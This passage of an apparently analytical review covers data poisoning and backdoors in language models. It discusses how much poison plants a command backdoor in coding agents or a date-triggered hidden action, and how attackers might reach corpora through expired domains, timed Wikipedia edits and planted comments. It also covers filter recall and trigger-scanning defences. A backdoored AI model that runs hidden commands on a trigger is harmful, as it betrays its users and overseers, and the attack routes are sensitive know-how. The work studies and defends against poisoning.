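The jump after supervised fine-tuning came from the model gaining the skill to act on what it had already learned, not from clean examples teaching it the planted action. A freshly pretrained model doesn't know that it should answer a request with a command, so it scores about zero on ordinary terminal tasks too. This also makes measurements from before supervised fine-tuning unreliable, so the experiment cannot show how much of the backdoor that stage removed. The two later stages can be compared with what came before, and they changed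 the backdoor little, apart from a slight decline with the rare string during reinforcement learning.

This result differs from that of the simulated alignment by Souly and colleagues, which nearly eliminated a backdoor with 2,000 examples. The difference is probably due partly to the clean data. Souly and colleagues trained directly against the planted behaviour, whereas training on clean terminal tasks shows a model what to do when the trigger is absent and leaves the behaviour's association with the trigger largely intact. Hu and colleagues also used 100 million tokens of poison, compared with a few poisoned batches for Pythia.

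Developers of commercial models do far more post-training than Hu and colleagues, whose reinforcement-learning stage had only 200 tasks. The experiment also left out midtraining, in which many developers now concentrate high-quality data after the main pretraining run, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on persistence is unknown. Midtraining comes before the model learns to act as an agent and can include billions of clean tokens, so it might weaken a backdoor more than their post-training did.

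### The runs with less poison

To poison 0.1% of this corpus, an attacker would have to supply about 500,000 documents of the length the researchers used. The researchers also tested smaller amounts of poison on the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string, doing one training run for each amount.

| Share of corpus | Poisoned tokens | Documents | Pass@32 | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
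| 0.1% | 100 million | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The backdoor was still detectable with 2,500 documents, but it was very weak. The agent produced the command at least once for 14 of the 1,000 requests (a Pass@32 of 1.4%), and in about 22 of the 32,000 responses (a single-attempt rate of 0.07%). It never produced the command on those requests when the trigger was absent, so the effect is probably real. The middle row has 20 times as much poison as the last but a lower success rate. Hu and colleagues attribute this to noise from single runs, and the difference between 8 requests and 14 is small enough to fit that explanation.

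The drop in the first row is exaggerated because the 20.0% comes from the best of the three runs that the researchers trained with 0.1% poison. The worst reached only 3.8%. Cutting the poison to 1/200 of that level lowered Pass@32 from somewhere between roughly 4% and 20% to about 1%.

Half a million tokens is slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters write gibberish. Yet the coding-agent attack almost failed, while the gibberish attack succeeded completely with a corpus up to 2.6 times larger. The number of documents an attack needs must therefore depend on something other than the size of the model and corpus. Two candidates are the planted behaviour, which is more complex in the coding-agent experiment, and post-training, which the gibberish models never went through.

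### How the required count depends on the behaviour

Zhang and colleagues measured gibberish after post-training, so their results help separate these two candidates. The next table compares the pretraining attacks. All used a corpus of 100 billion tokens except the first, which used corpora of 6 to 260 billion.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Clean training before the test | Poisoned tokens | Result |
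|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | None | 420,000 | Strong at every model size |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | Fine-tuning and preference training | 1 million | Clear effect |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | Fine-tuning and preference training | 10 million | About as strong as with 100 million |
| Hu and colleagues | Command, rare string | The same stages and reinforcement learning | 10 million | 0.8% Pass@32 |
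| Zhang and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests | Fine-tuning and preference training | 100 million | No consistent effect |
| Hu and colleagues | Command, rare string | The same stages and reinforcement learning | 100 million | 10.5% Pass@32 on average |

With 10 million poisoned tokens, the gibberish backdoor was close to its full strength after post-training, while the planted command barely appeared. Post-training alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the command needed so much more poison. The comparison isn't exact, because the two groups used different fine-tuning data and only Hu and colleagues added reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning changed their results little, so most of the gap probably comes from the difference between the two behaviours.

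There is good reason to expect this, because any gibberish counts as a success, whereas a working command is a specific sequence of tokens that the model has to produce in the middle of a task that usually calls for something else. Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command, which is still a fairly simple case. They did not test whether an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to the situation, such as a subtle weakness suited to whatever program the agent is editing.

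Fine-tuning experiments show a similar pattern. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with 4 billion parameters to take a hidden extra action whenever the date had reached a certain year. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean ones from 795 to 3,181, and counted the backdoor as planted if it worked at least 90% of the time. The backdoor never met that threshold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half the data, and it did so commonly only from about 1,000. Souly and colleagues had needed 50 to 90 samples to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German. The roughly tenfold gap may not be due entirely to the behaviour being taught, since the models and training settings also differed, and changing the learning rate alone had moved the German threshold from 20 samples to 90.

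Near the threshold, the attack's success depended on the random seed. Four runs with the same mixture of data but different seeds ended with almost identical training errors, yet their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A developer who watched only the training error could not have told which models had acquired the backdoor. Because results varied so widely, a single run near the minimum is weak evidence of how many examples an attack needs.

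The clean examples in this experiment helped to hide the backdoor. Each copied a poisoned conversation but had an earlier date and left out the extra action, so the model could learn from the pair that the action depended on the date. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models took the extra action without the trigger on at most 2% of requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. Clarke and colleagues similarly found that closely related clean data can tie a behaviour more tightly to its trigger.

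The complexity of the trigger matters as well. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, treats the trigger as a rule that sorts inputs into those that activate the backdoor and those that don't. A model poisoned through labelled examples has to learn this rule from them, so a rule that is hard to learn is just as hard to plant. If d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how varied the possible rules are, and ε is the acceptable error rate, then learning the hardest of these rules takes at least on the order of

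m = d/ε

examples. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the available rules can sort in every possible way, so a richer set of rules has a higher one. The bound is too loose to predict a count for a real language model, but it gives a reason to expect the count to rise as the rule becomes more complicated.

Kaneko tested the extreme case by fine-tuning models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two rules of the same form that each depended on a secret key. The models acquired the backdoor when the key made the rule easy to learn, but the attack did no better than chance when the key made it a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

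### Whether the count stays constant for an agent

None of this settles whether the number of documents needed to plant a command stays constant as models and corpora grow. Hu and colleagues' main experiment trained every model on the same corpus with the same amount of poison, so it tested the effect of model size but not of more clean text. Success rose with model size for both triggers. This adds to the evidence that larger models learn more from a given amount of poison, although larger models are also more capable agents and may just be better at reproducing a command they have learned.

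A few additional runs come closer because they trained each model on a corpus of roughly compute-optimal size. The table shows Pass@32 with the rare string, from one run per cell.

| Parameters | Corpus | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.0% | not tested | 20.8% |
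| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |

The values in each column would be similar if success depended only on the number of poisoned documents, and would fall from top to bottom if it depended only on their share of the corpus. The last column fits neither pattern. Its middle value is also higher than that of any of the three main runs of the same size, although those models had read ten times as many poisoned tokens, at four times the share of the corpus. Differences between seeds are evidently large enough to hide any trend.

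The failures with 250 documents are also weaker evidence against the constant-count finding than they seem, because the documents were much shorter than those Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues' 250 documents held about 50,000 tokens in total, roughly an eighth of the text in the successful gibberish attack. With ordinary text as the trigger, 250 documents failed at all three model sizes, and 2,500 failed at the two smaller ones.

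Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that a larger clean dataset gives no protection against a fixed number of poisoned examples, and in their experiment the number of poisoned examples predicted success far better than their percentage did. But their clean data varied only fourfold and never exceeded 3,181 examples. Nobody has yet run the equivalent of the 72-model experiment for a backdoor that makes an agent act. Such an experiment would need enough poison to succeed reliably, several seeds for each setting, and a corpus that grows while the number of poisoned documents stays the same.

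## Getting documents into a training corpus

All the pretraining experiments so far began with the poisoned documents already in the corpus. Hu and colleagues call this their only assumption. In practice, an outsider has to publish the text on a page that a crawler visits, and the page then has to get through the processing that turns web pages into training data. An attacker who needs 250 documents in the corpus may therefore have to publish many more.

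### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an attacker with little money could guarantee that their data would enter a popular dataset. They found two weaknesses, one in datasets that consist of links and one in datasets built from snapshots of Wikipedia.

Many large image datasets contain only a web address and a caption for each image, so anyone training on them has to download the images later. Before then, the domain behind an address can expire, and whoever buys it controls what the address returns. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset they priced. That is roughly 40,000 of the about 400 million images in LAION-400M.

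The researchers bought some of these domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) for each of ten targets. The trained model misclassified the chosen image for 60% of the targets. The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used this weakness and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who showed adverts on it.

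Language models are less exposed to this problem because their developers mostly use archives that store the text itself, such as Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. The weakness in Wikipedia snapshots does affect text, however. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawling of its live site, so dataset builders use copies that it releases on a regular schedule. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is present when a snapshot is made stays in that snapshot permanently.

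Carlini and colleagues used records of past edits and snapshots to estimate that an attacker who timed edits well could get at least 6.5% of them into a snapshot of the English Wikipedia. Estimates for other languages ranged from about 1% to 25%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expect that editing limits and account bans would keep a real attacker well below these figures. On the other hand, they assumed only one attempt per article.

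Zhang and colleagues used this estimate to argue that poisoning 0.1% of a corpus is practical. They put Wikipedia at 4.3% of Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models, and multiplied that by 6.5% to get about 0.27% of the whole corpus. That result is probably much too high. Dolma has about three trillion tokens, so a 4.3% share would be 129 billion, but the English Wikipedia has only a few billion words. If Wikipedia contributes 4 billion tokens, the result is about 0.009%. The calculation also treats 6.5% of articles as 6.5% of tokens, which would require the attacker to replace whole articles.

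The correction matters a great deal if an attack needs a fixed percentage of the corpus, because 0.009% is less than a tenth of the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues wanted to justify. It matters much less if an attack needs a fixed number of documents, because even 0.009% is 260 million tokens, over 600 times the text in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. But at a success rate of 6.5%, 250 successful edits would take about 3,800 attempts around the time of one snapshot, so the claim that 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles would be easy to produce seems optimistic.

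### What dataset maintainers changed

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six image datasets published a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) for each image. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests to their domains. The check protects users who turn it on from replaced images.

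The hash check is optional because it discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million exactly matched the originals. Most of the others had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or waiting before finalising a snapshot so that it would include editors' corrections. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism reverted from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots. Neither remedy would work for Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to check a page against and no editors to correct it.

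### Following a planted comment through the pipeline

Wikipedia is a small part of a modern corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger target, the comment sections of ordinary websites. To avoid harming real sites, they worked with stored copies of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive. Where a page had comments, they replaced them with short question-and-answer pairs that praised one company over a rival. They then processed the pages with the publicly released tools behind Dolma 3, the corpus used for Olmo 3.

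| Step | Share that passes this step | Share of all pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives the extraction of plain text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the filter for English | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes a classifier that scores quality | 47.1% | 0.13% |

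A comment already on a page had about a 4% chance of reaching the corpus. Most of the losses had little to do with the planted text, because the filters evaluate whole pages. Pages with their original comments passed the three filters 7.2% of the time, while altered pages passed 5.5% of the time. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds based on the filters' results, but survival did not rise significantly.

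The overall figure of 0.13% (0.15% in the paper's introduction) is larger than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. But it is an upper limit, because an attacker would have to post on every page with comments to reach it, or about 68 million pages in a crawl of two billion.

Graf and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no live test, that commercial developers may crawl and filter differently, and that websites may block automated comments in ways that aren't visible in a stored page. Of the roughly 373,000 pages with comments that they counted, only 23% had a form that accepted posts without an account, which suggests that barriers to posting could matter. Moderators may also delete a comment before a crawler arrives. By contrast, the filter for English could make their estimate too low, since a developer of a multilingual model would keep many of the pages it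 removed.

The researchers estimate that an attacker would have to target between 100,000 and 1 million pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus. However, the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments contain about a thirtieth as much text as the experiment's 250 documents, and nobody has shown that so little text would plant a backdoor.

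### How each step changes the count and the percentage

The steps between a web page and a training run affect the number of poisoned documents and their share of the training data differently, so how well these steps protect a model depends on whether an attack requires a certain number or a certain share.

**Crawl coverage.** A planted document has no effect if the crawler never visits its page or can't read it. Common Crawl stores the page as the server sends it and doesn't run the scripts that many sites use to load their content. This is why Graf and colleagues found no advertisers' text in over a million advertising slots. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the influence-operations research group DFRLab, describes the same effect on Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that distributes state media. Common Crawl had indexed many of its sites, but the archived pages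 DFRLab checked contained no article text.

Developers deduplicate training data by removing repeated documents, so a thousand copies of one article may count as one. This step made no difference in Graf and colleagues' test because it compared whole pages, and the comments were on different pages. It should have a much larger effect on websites that mainly republish the same articles.

**Quality filtering.** A filter lowers the poison count whenever it removes a page with planted text, for whatever reason. It lowers the poisoning rate only if it removes a larger share of poisoned pages than of clean ones. On the pages with comments, the difference between survival rates of 5.5% and 7.2% would cut the poisoning rate by about a quarter, while the count fell by almost 95%. Filters would probably remove gibberish more often than fluent comments. Zhang and colleagues note that perplexity filters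 may catch it, although developers do not apply every filter to every source. The OLMo developers, for example, did not filter Wikipedia for toxic text.

A developer who has more text than the training run needs may train on a random subsample. If 1,000 poisoned documents pass the filters and the developer keeps a tenth of the data, about 100 remain, give or take 20. Their percentage hardly changes because the clean text shrinks just as much. Subsampling therefore offers no protection if an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned documents, but it could make the attack fail if success depends on their number, as the constant-count finding suggests.

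Training on the whole corpus several times increases the model's exposures to poisoned documents without changing the poisoning rate. Four passes over a corpus with 100 poisoned documents produce 400 exposures, though the reworded biographies in the Hubble experiments suggest that these may teach the model less than 400 different documents would. If a developer repeats only the sources it considers best, any poisoned documents in those sources increase in both number of exposures and share of the training data.

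Some developers use a language model to rephrase web pages in cleaner prose. When Graf and colleagues did this to pages that had passed all the filters, claims favouring one company survived in 65% of documents, but the random characters of a gibberish attack survived in only 1.2%. Rewriting therefore almost eliminates the attack with the best evidence that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as models grow. It protects developers only if they train on the rewritten pages instead of the originals.

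### What planted comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on corpora containing their question-and-answer pairs. Each corpus had about 40 tokens per parameter. The planted text had no trigger and favoured one of two companies, such as Citroën over Renault. The researchers measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a new statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. An unpoisoned model did so a little over half the time.

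At a fixed poisoning rate of 0.001%, the effect before post-training grew from 3 percentage points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest. At a constant rate, a larger corpus contains more poisoned tokens, so researchers can compare models trained on similar amounts of poison at very different rates.

| Parameters | Corpus | Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens | Shift in preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
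| 65 million | 2.6 billion tokens | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 28 billion tokens | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 150 million | 6 billion tokens | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 points |
| 1.3 billion | 52 billion tokens | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points |

In the first two rows, about the same number of poisoned tokens had about the same effect, although one corpus was 11 times larger than the other. In the last two rows, the effect is weaker in the larger corpus, but the difference is far less than tenfold. The amount of poison predicts the results better than its percentage does, even for a claim that clean text could contradict. Direct comparisons of these companies may be rare in web text, in which case little of it would contradict the claim. The larger corpora were also used to train larger models, which may again have compensated for some of the dilution.

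Most of the effect disappeared after supervised fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data. With 0.1% poison, the shift fell from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. The larger models lost more of the effect, whereas Hu and colleagues' command backdoor was strongest in their largest agents. Ordinary chat data may weaken a preference more easily when it has no trigger. The shifts after fine-tuning are also close to the noise, since the 709-million-parameter model's shift was 0.9 points with 0.1% poison and 2.7 points with 0.01%.

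### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a large group of websites that publish pro-Russian news in many languages, is the best-known suspected attempt to seed training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on a European language model, says that the French agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024 and that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. According to Riddle, it has almost no genuine readers or followers, and nearly all its content comes from other pro-government blogs and media.

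The lack of readers led the American Sunlight Project, a research group, to suggest that the real audience is AI systems. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", but *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the group's article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes the aim only as a "potential intent". Two other sources give more direct evidence that people connected with Russian campaigns have had the idea. The Decoder quotes John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who allegedly supports such campaigns, telling a conference that more diverse information has more influence on AI training. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked plans by another organisation, the Social Design Agency, to build reference sites that would be collected into AI datasets. Neither source shows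 that the Pravda network had this aim or that any such plan worked.

Some of the network's text did reach Common Crawl, an archive that developers use. DFRLab found 37 pages from the network's English-language site there in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. One monthly crawl contains about two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in a single crawl, they would make up 0.002% of it. That is still 160 times the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, but the number is a poor guide to their effect, because the articles contain no rare trigger and compete with other reporting on the war in Ukraine. Deduplication would probably also remove many of them.

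DFRLab could not test whether the articles had reached a model's weights, the learned parameters. It used Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model that the public can download without its post-training, but that model's knowledge ends in December 2023, before most of the network's articles appeared. The group therefore tested older material by giving the model the first sentence of an article and checking whether it continued with the rest. It got these results:

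- **An RT article.** Common Crawl had archived this article by the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, at least 17 times. The model reproduced it almost word for word.
- **A Chinese state broadcaster's press release.** The model also reproduced this text, which had circulated through Glassbridge sites, almost word for word.
- **Doppelgänger.** Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one site in this Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of its content.

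These tests show that text from state media can reach a model's weights, but being in the archive doesn't guarantee that it will. Failure to recite a text is weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on it, since the Hubble tests detected traces of passages the model couldn't recite. Even a model that can finish an article from its first sentence may reject the article's claims when a user asks about them. DFRLab's conclusion that such content will "almost certainly skew" future answers goes beyond this evidence.

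### Search results and model weights

Much of the reporting on the network relies on chatbots' answers, which cannot establish whether its articles entered the training data. Many chatbots search the web and add the pages they find to the model's input before it answers. A false article can therefore affect an answer without having been in the training data, and the developer can prevent this by blocking the site.

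In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in 33% of answers. Some outlets took this as evidence that the claims had entered training data, including Meduza in *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). The answers alone are not enough to tell whether the chatbots got the claims from training or from search.

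*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in a Harvard Kennedy School journal in October 2025, criticised the NewsGuard report for not releasing its full set of questions and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation. The paper's researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, repeating them from Britain and Switzerland to collect 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited the network's sites. Only four answers used those sites to support a false claim.

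Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched stories on the network's sites. The researchers attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reliable sources. They argue that successful grooming would have affected a wider range of questions. Their evidence fits the data-void explanation well, but they collected it on a single day and acknowledge that their study is too small to generalise from confidently. Both explanations can also be true, since someone who wants to influence chatbots could deliberately publish on neglected subjects.

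Later audits also mostly concern search. According to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, the German broadcaster NDR counted over 800,000 articles on the network's German site in three years, but chatbots cited the network in only two of 30 queries. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports a larger study by the think tank Demos, which analysed 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six answers supported or amplified claims from a different Russian organisation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Demos highlighted false material that chatbots find on apparently credible sites when they search.

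There is better evidence that state media can influence a model's weights when the model trains on enough of it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found Chinese state-coordinated media in multilingual training corpora. Further pretraining on this material made models more favourable towards the Chinese government, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). The researchers chose the training data for that experiment, so it doesn't show how much an outsider's articles would change a model after a developer had filtered the data.

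A developer who knows about a network can also exclude it. *TildeOpen LLM* reports removing the Pravda network's domains from its training data, along with other domains under EU sanctions. This works because the network is public and publishes under identifiable addresses. A developer would have no list of domains to exclude if 250 documents were scattered across unrelated sites.

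## Finding a few hundred documents among billions

A developer without a list of suspect sites has to recognise poisoned documents by their content before training, or find the backdoor in the finished model. If an attack needs a nearly constant number of documents, screening gets harder as corpora grow, because the same few hundred poisoned documents are mixed with a larger number of clean ones.

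### The recall a filter needs

A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents it removes. If b poisoned documents reach the filter and the developer wants at most m to remain, the filter needs a recall of at least

R = 1 − m/b

When Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch, 100 poisoned documents failed to plant the gibberish backdoor, so m is 100 in the table. The last column gives the recall at which no more than 100 poisoned documents would remain in 95% of cases, assuming that the filter catches each one independently with the same probability.

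| Poisoned documents reaching the filter | Recall that leaves 100 on average | Recall that leaves at most 100 in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | about 65% |
| 1,000 | 90% | about 91.5% |
| 10,000 | 99% | about 99.2% |

Documents from one attack usually have a lot in common, so a real filter may remove nearly all of one attack's documents and hardly any of another's. High average recall over many attacks therefore doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch a particular one.

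The target of 100 comes from one simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and it is not a safe level for poison in general. Other attacks took from about 20 samples to well over 2,500 documents, depending on the planted behaviour and the training settings. Training repeatedly on the same data also changes the target. If four passes over 25 documents teach a model as much as one pass over 100, the recalls in the middle column rise to 90%, 97.5% and 99.75%.

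The developer knows neither m nor b. It can measure a filter's recall by inserting its own test documents, but the result applies only to attacks that resemble those documents.

By the same formula, an attacker has to supply m/(1 − R) documents to get m of them past a filter with recall R. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, applies this to a filter that catches 99.9% of poison. It assumes that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each must get through, although Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens. The attacker then needs to supply 287 million tokens, which the report calls "merely 0.00029%" of the corpus, implying a corpus of about 100 trillion tokens.

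The percentage makes the filter look weaker than it is. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, the filter raises the number an attacker must plant from 250 to 250,000. For the planted comments that Graf and colleagues studied, the attacker would have to target at least 100 million pages instead of at least 100,000, which is more than all the pages with comments in a crawl of two billion. A filter this good would make that kind of attack infeasible, but nobody has demonstrated one on pretraining text.

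### False alarms

A filter also flags clean documents by mistake. Suppose a corpus has 10 billion clean documents of 1,500 tokens each, about as much text as Llama-3 8B trained on. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of them flags 10 million. If the corpus also contains 250 poisoned documents and the filter catches 60% of those, only about one flagged document in 67,000 is poisoned. A reviewer who spent one minute on each flagged document would need more than 80 working years. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag at most one in 67 million clean documents.

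The developer can delete the flagged documents without reviewing them. Losing 0.1% of the corpus would do little harm overall, since ordinary quality filters already discard far more. But the losses would probably be uneven, because filters for unusual text are likely to flag rare languages, tables and technical notation. A model could therefore lose much of its data on some subjects. The developer also wouldn't learn whether anyone had poisoned the corpus, because the filter flags about 10 million documents either way.

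A second, more expensive filter could make review practical. Ten million documents of 1,500 tokens contain 15 billion tokens, a thousandth of the corpus, so a developer could afford to have a language model read them all. If that model also wrongly flagged 0.1%, about 10,000 clean documents would remain, which a person could check in about 170 hours at the same pace. But two filters that each catch 90% of poisoned documents catch only 81% together if their mistakes are independent. That is enough if 250 poisoned documents got in, but not if 1,000 did, because about 190 would escape.

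### How well tested filters work

Text filters have done poorly on poison that reads like ordinary writing. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests four defences against an attack that uses poisoned fine-tuning examples to extract proprietary data. Three were anomaly detectors, which learn what normal text looks like and flag exceptions, and the fourth was a language model that judged the quality of each example. The anomaly detectors examined instructions, responses and the two together. Most configurations detected no poisoned examples, because the examples were relevant to the subject and contained nothing harmful or garbled. This matters for the two-stage approach, which relies on a language model to recognise poison.

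*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for image-text data that has done much better. For an attack to work, a small group of poisoned examples has to push training in the same direction, so they must share a pattern even if each looks normal alone. The filter uses existing image and text models to compute six features, without training the model it is meant to protect. These include whether similar images have similar captions, how often a short phrase recurs in the corpus, and whether a caption fits its neighbours better after one phrase is deleted. The filter then ranks all examples by these features and selects those near the top of several rankings. It sets the number to remove without requiring the amount of poison as an input.

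Across 19 combinations of attack and training setup, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of them, the attack's measured effect after training on the filtered data was at most 1%. At those average rates, a filter applied to the earlier example would leave about 4 of 250 poisoned documents, 16 of 1,000 or 160 of 10,000. It would also remove 540 million of 10 billion clean documents, a loss that a developer with text to spare could perhaps tolerate.

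These rates may not carry over to language-model pretraining. Several of the features compare images with captions, so they have no direct equivalent in plain text. The poison would also be extremely sparse, since 250 documents among 10 billion is one in 40 million. At that scale, a shared phrase is weak evidence of poisoning, because many product names, usernames and standard notices recur in a few hundred documents. Li and colleagues report that the filter sometimes fails against attackers who adapt to it and removes data from corpora that contain no poison.

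Some poisoned documents may not contain the planted behaviour in any recognisable form. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and others in which a model learned responses to particular prompts that never appeared in its training data. They conclude that filtering alone cannot rule out a backdoor.

A developer can also weight documents by source, and Hu and colleagues suggest favouring trusted sources over anonymous web text. Halving the amount of anonymous text halves the expected number of poisoned documents from it, without anyone having to recognise them. It also discards half of the clean anonymous text, and it does not protect against poison in trusted sources.

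### Recovering a trigger from a model

After training, the developer has one model to inspect instead of billions of documents. A false-alarm rate of a few percent is then manageable, because a person can investigate every alarm. The difficulty is finding the trigger, because nobody can try every possible string.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, narrow the search by getting the model to reproduce its own poisoned training examples. Their scanner needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It works in four steps:

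1. **Extracting text.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different generation settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. **Finding repeated strings.** It collects strings that recur in these outputs as possible triggers.
3. **Scoring the candidates.** It places each string before ordinary prompts and measures how the model's internal processing and output change.
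4. **Testing the best ones.** It checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The scoring step combines three signs of a trigger, averaged over several prompts:

score = w₁ × attention + w₂ × entropy + w₃ × log-likelihood of the normal answer

Attention is how strongly the model draws on one part of its input when processing another. Backdoored models draw little on the trigger when processing the rest of the prompt, and seem to process the trigger almost separately. Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is, and it falls when the trigger forces a fixed response. The trigger also makes the normal answer less likely. A real trigger should therefore have a low score. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each sign counts, and the full formula has further terms that exclude empty or repetitive outputs.

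The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves, and 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed hostile phrase and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on the clean models, but with only 13 of them, the actual rate could be as high as about 21% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Partial triggers often activated the backdoor, so the scanner did not always have to recover the exact string. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time.

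All of these backdoors came from fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well the scanner would find one planted by 250 documents in pretraining. The scanner prompts the model with chat formatting, which may be worse at drawing out web documents that the model was trained on only once, long before post-training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best on backdoors that trigger a fixed response and cannot examine models available only through an online service. The company recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

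### Finding poison that has no trigger

Microsoft's released scanner worked in a narrower range of cases when tested independently. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran it on four models with explicit triggers, and it flagged two. It flagged none of 18 models whose poisoned behaviour appeared whenever they did a certain task, such as writing a short verse. Those models had no trigger string to recover.

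The researchers designed their own method for this second kind of poisoning. It compares a fine-tuned model with the base model from which the developer made it, using only their outputs. For each of 141 candidate tasks, it gives both models the same text and compares the probabilities they assign to the next token. If these are p and q, with average m = (p + q)/2, the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

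D = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. D is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The method keeps the three tasks with the largest average difference. It then samples responses to those tasks and looks for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses but in none of the base model's.

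In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned 108 copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples trained each copy to insert chosen content, such as a name or a sentence, when it did the target task. The method identified the right task for 56 of the 108 models in the first run, and for 55 and 53 in two reruns with newly sampled responses. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

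The overall rate of just over half understates how well the method works, because many of the attacks had hardly worked. The method named the right task for 45 of the 53 models in which the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses, but for only 11 of the other 55. The next table shows how each stage performed with different amounts of poison.

| Poisoned examples | Models | Right task among the top three | Poison detected when the method was told the task |
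|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 18 | 15 |
| 30 | 36 | 25 | 24 |
| 50 | 36 | 30 | 25 |

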